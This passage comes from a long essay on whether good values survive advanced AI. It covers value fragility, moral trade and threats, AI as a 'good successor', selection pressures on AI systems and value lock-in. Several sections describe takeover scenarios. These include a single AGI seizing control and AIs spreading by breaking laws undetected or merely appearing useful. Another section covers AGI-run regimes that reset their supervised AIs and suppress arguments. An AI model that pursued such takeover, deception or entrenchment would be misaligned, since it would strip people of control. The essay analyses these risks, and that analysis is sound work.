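3. Thinking harder won't bring them back together. If an engineer has false beliefs about steel, her bridge falls down, but nothing similar happens to someone whose goals are wrong.
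4. Different people start with different values.
5. So if almost anybody else gained that much power and optimised for their own values, you would find the result nearly worthless.

The same reasoning implies that only your present self could safely control the universe. You couldn't trust yourself next year, because a book, a love affair or even indigestion might have changed your values slightly by then.

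Carlsmith doesn't believe this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either. But anyone who rejects it has to say which step of the argument fails, and the answer may make AI look less dangerous too.

He finds some support for the argument among his friends, several of whom would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss or life in an experience machine, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city but end in different towns. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong. Taken to extremes, though, utilitarianism might lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and religious morality might lead to everyone singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

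The weak point is step 2, which is only a claim that values *can* diverge. Carlsmith himself thinks its defenders need to say much more about when and why this happens. If you and your neighbour disagreed only slightly about every possible policy, you would lose little by letting her choose, however hard she optimised. The argument therefore works only if people disagree a great deal about extreme futures. Alexander's examples suggest that some do, but they don't show that most people would want anything so extreme.

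### Hanson on descendants with different values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people's descendants will probably have very different values even if nobody builds AGI. Human values have already changed a lot, and he thinks this was due more to competition and chance than to careful reflection. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he points out that if the next changes come soon, people alive today could come into conflict with more powerful descendants.

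He compares this with the fear that a single AI will rapidly improve itself, take over and kill everyone. In that scenario the descendants are machines, and the change is much faster, which he finds implausible. A lone AI is also less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that it matters much whether our descendants are made of metal. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, attributes people's hostility to AI partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change.

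His comparison could make people less afraid of AI or more afraid of their own descendants, and it doesn't establish which reaction is right. The point about property is also a large concession. Most people care more about whether they and their children survive than about what somebody values in the year 3000. Laws might not protect them once AIs held most of the hard power.

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports a debate about how far human values could change. Hanson's opponent said that some core values, such as wanting to be happy, have changed little, and that biological creatures couldn't come to value just anything. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be. Both could be partly right. A warrior who ranks honour above happiness still feels pain and usually wants his children to live. If people's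 descendants kept even that much, their world would have considerable value on most views, although it might be far from the best.

### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

One could escape Carlsmith's argument by claiming that people's values would converge if they reflected properly, which is also the hope behind coherent extrapolated volition. He calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's mind to be a mess of conflicting drives, so small details would determine where its reflection ends up, but Carlsmith points out that human minds look rather like that too.

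Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, don't expect convergence to be enough either. People would have to converge widely on the right view and care enough to act on it. If there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, the correct view might be so strange that people who learned it wouldn't want to follow it. If there are no such truths, people who start from different values have little reason to arrive at the same narrow set of values.

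AGI could help by explaining every argument patiently and correcting factual mistakes. That should settle disputes that depend on facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime. But a man who enjoys his patriotism might tell his AI not to question it, and two people who know the same facts might still disagree about whether a copy of a happy life is worth as much as a new one.

In the 2009 discussion of Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, one reader said he might be horrified by a future built on humanity's combined values. Another replied that his horror probably wouldn't last. That could mean he would come to understand why the future was good, or only that he would get used to it. His acceptance would be reassuring only in the first case, and an observer might find it hard to tell which had happened.

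### Are people's values close enough already?

Carlsmith thinks a great many humans, if given absolute power, would do far better than an AI that maximizes paperclips, both by not killing everyone and by making the future a nice place to live. Humans have similar bodies, brains and upbringings, so their values may be similar enough that the remaining differences don't matter much.

But the usual argument for fragility doesn't establish how small a difference in values must be to be safe. Anyone who exempts humans from the argument needs a reason, and some possible reasons could also apply to AI. If human dictators would do well because they share a few essentials, such as caring about conscious beings, then an AGI might need only those essentials. If the reason is instead that their selfish wants can be fully satisfied, people could try to build an AGI with wants like that.

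We know that humans are conscious and that most of them care about somebody else, but we know neither about a future AGI. That is a reason to prefer a randomly chosen person to a randomly chosen machine, but not to trust every person. Carlsmith mentions Stalin, and Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

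Similar values also don't always lead to agreement. If Bob wants the best of everything for himself and Sally wants the same for herself, they have nearly identical minds but completely opposed goals. Sally would be badly off in a universe run for Bob, even though no AI could resemble her as closely as he does.

### Sharing the future instead of choosing a ruler

Courts, elections and rival powers usually stop anyone from gaining absolute power, so people rarely have to find out what their neighbours would do with it. Carlsmith therefore thinks the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. Much of the argument's horror comes from imagining any single agent as dictator of the universe.

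Spreading power among many AGIs wouldn't be enough, though. He imagines one AI that wants staples trading with another that wants thumbtacks, perhaps peacefully, while all the humans are dead. Somebody with decent values needs enough power to protect what they care about.

A reader objected that people don't normally lose out when the world gains agents with different values. Each person had a larger share of power when there were 800 million people than when there were 8 billion, but it isn't obvious that life was better then. The reader thinks humans could also fare well in a world with many AIs, provided the AIs weren't warlike and didn't unite against them. That proviso matters a lot because more people usually means more trade, and trade protects people only while they have something to offer.

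*Convergence and Compromise* argues that the most likely way to reach a mostly great future is for some people to aim at what is good and then bargain with everyone else. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges between people with different moral views that each side thinks make the world better. An online encyclopedia entry, also titled *Moral trade*, gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals, and Paul, who cares more about poverty. If Greg donates to an anti-poverty charity in exchange for Paul becoming a vegetarian, both think they have gained from the deal.

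Such deals could be very valuable in space. Suppose two groups each control half of 20 billion galaxies. One wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy minds, and the other wants only to keep the Milky Way as a home for traditional human life. If the second group gives up its other galaxies in return for all of the Milky Way, both get nearly everything they want.

Compromise is harder if both groups want as many galaxies as possible for different kinds of bliss. Each gets half, and neither gains by trading galaxies. With a thousand such groups, each gets a thousandth of the galaxies and considers the rest wasted. But if they could design a mind that every group considered 80% as good as its own favourite, filling the universe with those minds would give each group 80% of what it wanted instead of 0.1%.

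Trade therefore helps most when people want different things or have ideals that can be combined. It also requires power to still be divided. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists intense concentration of power and majorities banning what minorities value most among the things that could prevent such trade. If a single AGI took control before anyone had made these deals, people would have nothing to offer it. If people instead chose to hand over power, they could first agree on how to divide the future and have the AGI enforce the agreement.

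### The problem of threats

A group that can trade can also make threats. Suppose one group cares deeply about preventing suffering. Another has no interest in suffering for its own sake, but threatens to create a galaxy full of tortured minds unless the first group hands over ten galaxies. If the first group gives in, threats become worth making and others will make them. If it refuses, the second group might carry out the threat to make its next one more believable.

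It wouldn't take many carried-out threats to ruin the future. Suppose 98% of resources go to happy lives and 2% go to carrying out threats, and each unit of misery is 50 times as bad as a unit of happiness is good. The total is 98 − 2 × 50, or −2, which is worse than an empty universe. Forethought also warns that threats could cost the future much of its value or leave it worse than nothing, and that preventing them might be quite hard.

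Threats are especially dangerous because whoever makes them chooses what the victims most want to avoid. A paperclip maximiser would ordinarily have no particular reason to create suffering, but it would have one if it were bargaining with people who hated suffering. A world divided among many powers therefore isn't necessarily safer than one with a single ruler. The divided world would need some way to keep anyone from gaining by threats, and an AGI trusted by all sides might be able to provide it.

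### Could an AI be a good successor?

An AI that doesn't share human values might still do something worthwhile with the universe. In 2018 Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth more than 0.9.

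When he had to guess, he estimated that unaligned AIs' use of the universe would recover 25% of the expected value that people lose by building them. He thought more reflection could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. Even at 25%, the average unaligned AI would fall far below his standard, though some might meet it.

He thinks many people are too optimistic because they picture AIs as humanity's children, when AIs could just as well be like companies. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and it isn't clear that this would be worth anything. He also worries that companies will build AIs that are very good at winning sympathy, so that anyone who doubts their worth looks like a monster.

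But he thinks some unaligned AIs could be good successors, which others deny. His argument starts from the golden rule. Suppose many civilisations each face a 10% risk of destroying themselves when they build AI. Instead of taking that risk, each could simulate the evolution of another civilisation and hand its world over to that one. If all of them did this, they would in effect swap homes, and none would go extinct.

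Ruthless civilisations could exploit the plan by accepting a new world without giving up their own. Each civilisation would therefore test the simulated one first and hand over power only if the simulated one would have done the same for others. Christiano adds that people can't be sure they aren't in such a test themselves. He calls the plan completely insane and hopelessly impractical. He aims to show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and that if so, there are probably many more.

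One reader objected that an AI chosen because it is kind and cooperative is aligned in the sense that matters. That is partly a dispute about words, because Christiano uses "aligned" for an AI that is trying to do what its operators want. The simulated civilisation isn't aligned in that sense, but it shares some of our most important values, so the example doesn't show that an AI without any of those values could create a good future.

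How much people would share with another mind probably depends on where it came from. In the 2009 discussion, a commenter gave these rough guesses about the chance that it would have something like three human traits:

| Trait | Evolved aliens | A paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| Human-style boredom, with a steady desire for novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

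The commenter's brief reason for the first guess was that natural selection can arrive by chance at learning from rewards more easily than at careful planning. *In Praise of Boredom* also leaves open whether aliens would feel boredom as people do. The guesses about the paperclip maximiser rest on the assumption that it arose from self-improving code or a careless programmer, and they reveal little about AI trained on human text. Another reader complained that the guesses lacked supporting arguments.

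### Would a capable mind discover what is right?

Some people hope that an AGI wouldn't need human values, because it would work out the moral truth for itself and act on it. That hope depends on several claims, and each is open to doubt:

1. *There are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.* Moral realists believe this and anti-realists deny it, and philosophers haven't settled the question.
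2. *A sufficiently capable mind would find them.* It could check its physics by experiment, but no experiment shows whether pleasure matters more than freedom. According to *Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value*, Carlsmith finds it implausible that all sufficiently intelligent agents would converge on the moral truth.
3. *Knowing the truth would motivate it.* Philosophers call this moral internalism. A machine might conclude that torture is wrong in the way that a historian concludes that the Aztecs thought an action was sacred, without feeling any pull to act accordingly.
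4. *That motive would outweigh its other goals.* People often know that they should give more to charity and still buy a new phone.

Yudkowsky's argument that AI is dangerous includes the premise that internalism is false. The economist Caplan (2016) replied that the term was too jargony for him to judge, but he agreed that AIs aren't "automatically nice".

If each of the four claims had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be about a 24% chance that all four were true. That chance would be worth something, but it would be too low to rely on. People could improve it by training an AI to want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. The last two claims would then depend on good engineering instead of on the nature of morality. But the AI would still have to work out what is right, and its makers would need some idea of what counts as success.

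Even if an AGI followed the moral truth, people might not enjoy the result. If that truth were that only pleasure matters, the AGI might replace everybody with more efficient pleasure-seekers, and a committed moral realist would have to call that a good future.

A weaker hope is that competition favours minds that value knowledge and intelligence for their own sake, so no mind capable of taking over the universe would care only about paperclips. That may be true of minds that evolve among rivals, but it doesn't show that they would be kind or conscious, and it might not hold for a mind that had already beaten all its rivals. A mind also wouldn't have to abandon its goals on discovering that they were an accident of training, just as people don't stop loving their children when they learn that this love is a product of evolution.

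### Would the AIs' own lives count?

The future might also be valuable because AIs themselves have good lives. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people underestimate this because they picture a paperclip maximiser, or assume that an unaligned AI would have more or less random preferences. Real AIs might be conscious and have rich desires.

For a total utilitarian, being unsure whether AIs are conscious needn't make much difference. Suppose humans are certainly conscious and AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious. If conscious AIs would have lives as good as ours, a civilisation of AIs has 70% of the expected value of a human one of the same size. The AIs could make up the difference by being 43% more numerous, or happier by the same proportion. Humans mostly don't try to maximise total happiness in the universe, so human control of the galaxies wouldn't guarantee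 a good result by utilitarian standards.

But the calculation assumes that conscious AIs would live well. An AGI that didn't care about welfare might create minds that suffered while they worked, if pain were an efficient way to control them. That future could be worse than extinction. Christiano argues that we shouldn't expect many valuable experiences to appear by accident when nobody is trying to create them. A critic in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* doubts that most future beings will come from economic production. If the critic is right, the value of the future depends more on what kinds of beings those in charge choose to create than on what workers feel.

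The argument also does little to address the concerns of people alive now. Someone who cares about her children has good reason to want an AGI that protects them, even if a universe of happy machines would contain just as much happiness without them.

Caring about an AI's welfare isn't a reason to put it in charge, just as caring about a child isn't a reason to let her run the country. Christiano stresses this distinction. He thinks people should aim for aligned AI even if they know how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, because they could still choose the successor later.

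However, keeping that choice open might involve mistreating AIs. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if people create AIs that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and losing control of them. For example, developers might want to rewrite a conscious AI's goals or shut it down for safety, but doing that to a person could be a serious wrong. People could avoid the dilemma for a while by not building conscious AIs, but they would first have to know which AIs are conscious.

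## Would good values last for thousands or millions of years?

If an AGI with good values takes charge of a future that could last for millions of years, those values might disappear through *value drift*, a gradual change in the values that guide a person, a society or an AI system. They might instead last forever, along with any flaws they have. This would be *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can change the values or institutions that guide the future any more.

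### When enjoying life is a disadvantage

Evolution produced beings who joke, fall in love and make music, but they might not survive further evolution. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines that people can copy their minds into computers. A mind that earns more can pay for more copies of itself, so natural selection could transform the population very quickly. He worries about two results.

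One risk is that minds gradually replace the parts of themselves that make them conscious. An accountant who lives in a computer might replace her arithmetic with a faster module, then her memory, then her judgement, each time to help her keep her clients. At some point nobody conscious is left, though the accounting still gets done. If everyone did the same, civilisation would be rich but contain no experience, even though nobody had decided to replace people with machines.

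The other possibility is that minds stay conscious but stop having fun. Bostrom suggests that people enjoy things like dancing, humour and art partly because these once helped their ancestors show off their health and intelligence. If employers could learn what a mind is good at by inspecting its code, showing off would be a waste of time, and the most successful minds might do nothing but dull work.

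Even a small handicap can cause this. Suppose minds that never rest multiply by 5% a year, while minds that spend a tenth of their gains on enjoying life multiply by 4.5%. If the two groups start the same size, the first will outnumber the second by about 118 to one after a thousand years.

Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards. In this example, taxing a tenth of the restless minds' gains would remove their advantage. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, so he thinks the remedy might require a *singleton*, a single decision-maker at the highest level. A world government or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and an AGI that controlled everything would be one.

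### Which AI systems would spread?

Selection could act on AI systems too, as Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It doesn't require genes, only that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Web browsers meet all three conditions. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Chrome. AI systems probably do too, since companies adapt them to different tasks, build new ones from old ones and imitate whatever sells.

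Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI can do everything the first one can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught, so it will usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. Building a kind AI doesn't solve the problem if someone else's less kind AI outcompetes it.

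This could happen fast, because it depends on the number of generations, and AI generations could be short. Suppose one AI in a million is less scrupulous than the rest, and its type makes 1% more copies than the others in each generation. That type would be half the population after about 1,400 generations, which would take around 35,000 years for humans but less than four years for AI systems with a new generation every day.

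But selection favours whatever spreads best, which isn't always selfishness. People bred dogs to be friendly by choosing which ones had puppies. If customers and courts reliably caught the AI that broke the law, the honest one would spread instead. Hendrycks answers that an AI can also spread by merely appearing useful, which is harder to select against.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises a different objection, that language models have no drive to survive, dominate or compete, because they never had to keep themselves alive and they get their goals from their users. That may be true of today's models, but selection can work without any such drive, as it does on viruses. The objection is stronger while people choose which systems to copy than it would be if AI systems designed their own successors.

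Hendrycks's argument also requires competition, and he accepts that global coordination could prevent that competition. A single AGI in charge of everything could decide which systems to copy.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Competition could change a society's institutions even if every AI system in them did exactly what its owner asked. People can steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues worry more about losing the protection people get from being needed. They think its importance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

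States, for example, have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even dictatorships had to educate their people to grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. A state with AI workers and AI soldiers wouldn't have the same reason to educate anyone.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. A sect that forbids farming, for instance, will soon have no members left. But if AI systems could sustain an ideology without human followers, it could survive however much it harmed people.

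These changes could reinforce each other. People might ask the state to protect their wages, but the companies that profit from replacing them could spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising. The danger might also be hard to see in time. In one simple model Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as machines take over some tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is extremely rich.

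*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like this one assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their power. That is a fair criticism, because if millions of people lost their incomes, the unrest might stop companies from building data centres. But an interruption might only delay the outcome, and severe unrest would be a disaster too.

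The argument is also about incentives, which people or an AGI could change, so it is less fatalistic than the claim that machines' physical needs will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. It is strongest if the AGIs running these institutions don't care about people. AGIs that cared about people for their own sake wouldn't need any other reason to feed them, but they might then be outcompeted by rivals that didn't feed people.

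### Compete now and enjoy life later

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that kindness needn't be much of a handicap when civilisations compete. He imagined two civilisations that start to spread through space at about the same time. One wants to create rich, happy lives, and the other only wants to spread as fast as it can. The kind civilisation can compete by also spreading as fast as it can and creating the happy lives afterwards.

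Its probes would only need to carry some extra instructions about what to do at the end. Shulman guessed that this might slow them down by one part in a trillion. When their rivals had travelled 10 billion light years, the probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind, and luck would make a bigger difference.

The race also has an end, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light years are within reach. A tiny handicap therefore has limited time to build up. Once no unclaimed galaxies are left, the kind civilisation can start using its resources for other things. If the race took 10 billion years and the resources lasted for a trillion, the race would have taken up only 1% of its time.

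Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation that controlled much of the frontier early, but he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person who has it. Another reader worried that civilisations might have to keep spending heavily on defence, and that the probes might suffer.

The strategy works less well in a competition that never ends. A company that put off treating people well until it had no more rivals might put it off forever. The strategy also requires values to survive billions of years in which their holders behave like ruthless competitors. Shulman thought machines could preserve their values that long because they can copy information far more accurately than animals copy their genes.

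### How to keep values the same for a million years

If machines can preserve good values that well, they can preserve bad ones too. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible to keep almost any set of values fixed for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Governments have changed because enemies invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new ideas, or supporters rebelled. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. A world government that relied on loyal AGIs would have no foreign enemies, and its officials and soldiers wouldn't grow old or change sides. But old age may not have mattered much, since one analysis that Finnveden and colleagues cite suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without it.

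Such a government could preserve its values like this:

1. *Record them in detail.* A written constitution can't tell anyone what its authors would have thought about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could. The founders might discuss thousands of hard cases with an AGI and then preserve it, or even preserve copies of their own minds.
2. *Keep many copies.* Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong between checks. If there are three copies and the majority decides, the chance of an error falls to about three in 10,000. With 11 copies it falls to about one in two billion.
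3. *Check the AGIs that do the work.* These have to learn new things, and learning might change their goals. The government could reset them often and have other AGIs supervise them. For difficult decisions, it could wake several fresh copies of the original mind, give them the arguments in different orders and see whether they agreed.
4. *Keep control.* The government would have to stop anyone else from building weapons that could destroy it, or from settling parts of space that it didn't control.

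If a philosophical argument kept changing the AGIs' minds, the government could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme case, the government could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no new questions came up.

Finnveden and colleagues say that preserving values for this long is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that people can give AGIs the goals they intend. They are most confident about a million years on Earth, because a civilisation willing to stagnate could last that long without changing at all. They also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless aliens disrupt it.

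Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his own series of essays on AI and the long-term future, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the missing detail, but no institution like the one it describes has ever existed.

### What could still change them?

Error correction can protect the words of an instruction but not their meaning. Suppose the founders ban child labour, and a thousand years later somebody creates a mind that is one day old and knows as much as an adult. An AGI would have to decide whether the ban applies to it. A long series of such decisions, each of them sensible, could lead far from what the founders wanted. Finnveden and colleagues admit they can't rule out every kind of drift that learning might cause. AI agents already drift from their goals during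 long tasks, though restarting them removes that kind of drift.

Majority votes help only if the copies make different mistakes. If 11 copies of a mind share a weakness for a certain bad argument, they will probably all fall for it and vote the same way. Finnveden and colleagues are also unsure about computer security, since a single hack might do more damage in a very centralised world than in a divided one.

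Natural disasters are less of a threat to machines than to people. Ord put the existential risk from them at about one in 10,000 this century. If the risk stayed the same, people would have only a 37% chance of surviving them for a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because their dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and machines could use nuclear power until the dust cleared.

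Aliens might be powerful enough to end a lock-in, but Finnveden and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet them for billions of years, so people suffering under a bad lock-in could wait a very long time for rescue.

### How small does the risk have to be?

Suppose a civilisation with good values has a small chance, *r*, of losing them permanently each century. If *r* stays constant, the chance of still having them after *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. As with Yampolskiy's demand for complete safety, the most important question is whether the risk keeps falling.

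| Risk of permanent loss per century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% | Almost zero |
| 1% at first, then half as much each century | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1%, then 1/2%, then 1/3%, and so on | 95% | 91% | 85% |
| 1% at first, halving until it reaches 0.001% and then staying there | 98% | 89% | Almost zero |

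A civilisation facing a constant risk of 0.1% per century is very safe for a few thousand years. But to have even a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would have to keep that risk below about one in 14,000 per century.

The risk doesn't have to halve every century, as the third row shows, but it does have to keep falling. The last civilisation in the table looks as safe as the second for 10,000 years, but it has almost no chance of lasting a billion.

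These figures treat every loss as permanent. Suppose instead that a civilisation has a 0.1% chance of losing its good values each century and, once they are lost, a 10% chance per century of recovering them. In the long run it would have good values about 99% of the time. Drift is therefore most dangerous when it leads to a state that nobody can leave, and much less frightening when people can recover from it, as some societies did when they abolished slavery.

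An open society also risks ending up in such a state. If there is a 0.1% chance each century that some group makes its own values permanent, there is a 99.995% chance that this happens within a million years. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point, and conclude that over a long enough time most societies will probably stabilise in some way. So a society that wants to stay open has to make lock-in difficult and keep it difficult, because it can't rely on everybody's continued good sense.

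### Keeping mistakes or risking decay

An AGI that kept today's values from changing would also preserve their mistakes, but values that can change may get worse through competition, manipulation or bad luck.

Which danger is greater depends on how good today's values are and how reliably people would improve them. Suppose locking them in now would lead to a future worth 40% of the best feasible one, while leaving them open would lead to a future worth either 90% or nothing. Leaving them open is then the better choice if the chance of improvement is above 44%. Someone who thinks today's values are nearly right would want much better odds, as would someone who fears that open values could lead to a future full of suffering, which would be worse than nothing.

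Values could be locked in only partly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, an AGI might permanently enforce fair elections and a ban on the worst weapons, and leave everything else to the voters.

This would prevent a coup, but protecting the voting from subtler changes would be harder. Someone who could create a million digital minds that shared her opinions might win any election she liked. And if AI systems produced most of the news, entertainment and companionship, the ideas that best exploited people's weaknesses might win. The AGI would need rules about who may vote and what counts as manipulation. Making those rules permanent would preserve the mistakes of whoever wrote them, but allowing changes might let somebody take control.

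### A long reflection

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) discusses a *long reflection*, in which humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe. It would then take as long as it needed, perhaps many centuries, to decide what to do with the universe, and would put off irreversible steps until it had decided.

A civilisation that spent 10,000 years reflecting before it acted would probably lose only a few millionths of the resources it could use, because galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years. The greater danger is that something goes wrong in the meantime. At a constant risk of 0.1% per century, the civilisation would have about a 10% chance of losing everything while it waited. If acting at once would lead to a future worth 50% of the best, reflection would have to raise that above about 55% to be worth the risk. If the risk instead started at 1% per century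 and halved each century, the chance of losing everything would be only about 2%, so making itself safe first matters more than starting soon.

Hanson has objected that only a very strong world government could stop people from making changes that others couldn't undo. One group that sent its own probes to other galaxies, or rewrote its members' minds to make them more competitive, could decide the outcome for everyone before the others had finished deliberating. A government strong enough to stop such groups might also refuse to give up its power at the end. An AGI with no ambitions of its own could do the enforcing instead, but people would have to trust it with the same power that makes lock-in possible.

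It is also unclear how anyone would know that the reflection had finished. As Carlsmith and others have pointed out, people who reflect carefully may not agree, and their values could drift as they deliberate. People would also have to make sure that a rule against irreversible changes didn't become an excuse for leaving existing wrongs alone, such as keeping animals in factory farms for ten thousand years while deliberating about whether to free them.

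Most people would probably prefer to leave the philosophy to others anyway. That would give a small group of enthusiasts, or their AI advisers, a great deal of influence over the result.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has more recently proposed aiming for what he calls *viatopia*, a society on course for a near-best future even though nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, people with many different moral views could flourish, most options would still be open, and people would make the biggest decisions after careful thought. Such a society would be in a position a little like that of a student who doesn't know what career she wants but stays healthy, gets a good education and avoids debt.

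This is less demanding than a long reflection. People wouldn't have to stop everything while they thought, and they wouldn't all have to reach the same conclusion, since groups with different ideals could bargain. It also fits MacAskill's view that we know almost nothing about what the best futures would be like. Someone that uncertain has a good reason to avoid committing to one of them.

The main difficulty is knowing whether a society is heading toward a good future when nobody can describe that future. A student's health and education are useful in almost any career, and peace, wealth and free discussion are probably useful for almost any good future. But some of these goals conflict. Letting everyone experiment freely makes it harder to stop someone from building a terrible weapon, but the surveillance needed to prevent this would also provide much of what a permanent dictatorship needs.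 Keeping options open can also mean keeping bad ones open. For example, an AGI that refused to rule anything out would have to let people create minds that suffer.

Diversity could also disappear without anyone attacking it. Bostrom's restless minds could come to dominate just by multiplying slightly faster than the others. A society that wanted many ways of life to survive would have to keep faster-growing communities from crowding out the rest, for example by giving each community a fixed share of resources however fast it grew. That rule would have to last as long as the competition did, so even viatopia would need something close to a small lock-in.

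People couldn't learn much about the very long term by watching such a society. A civilisation with a constant 0.1% risk per century would have a 90% chance of surviving its first 10,000 years, while one whose risk started at 1% and halved every century would have a 98% chance. After 10,000 peaceful years, people would find it very hard to tell from the record alone which of the two they were living in.
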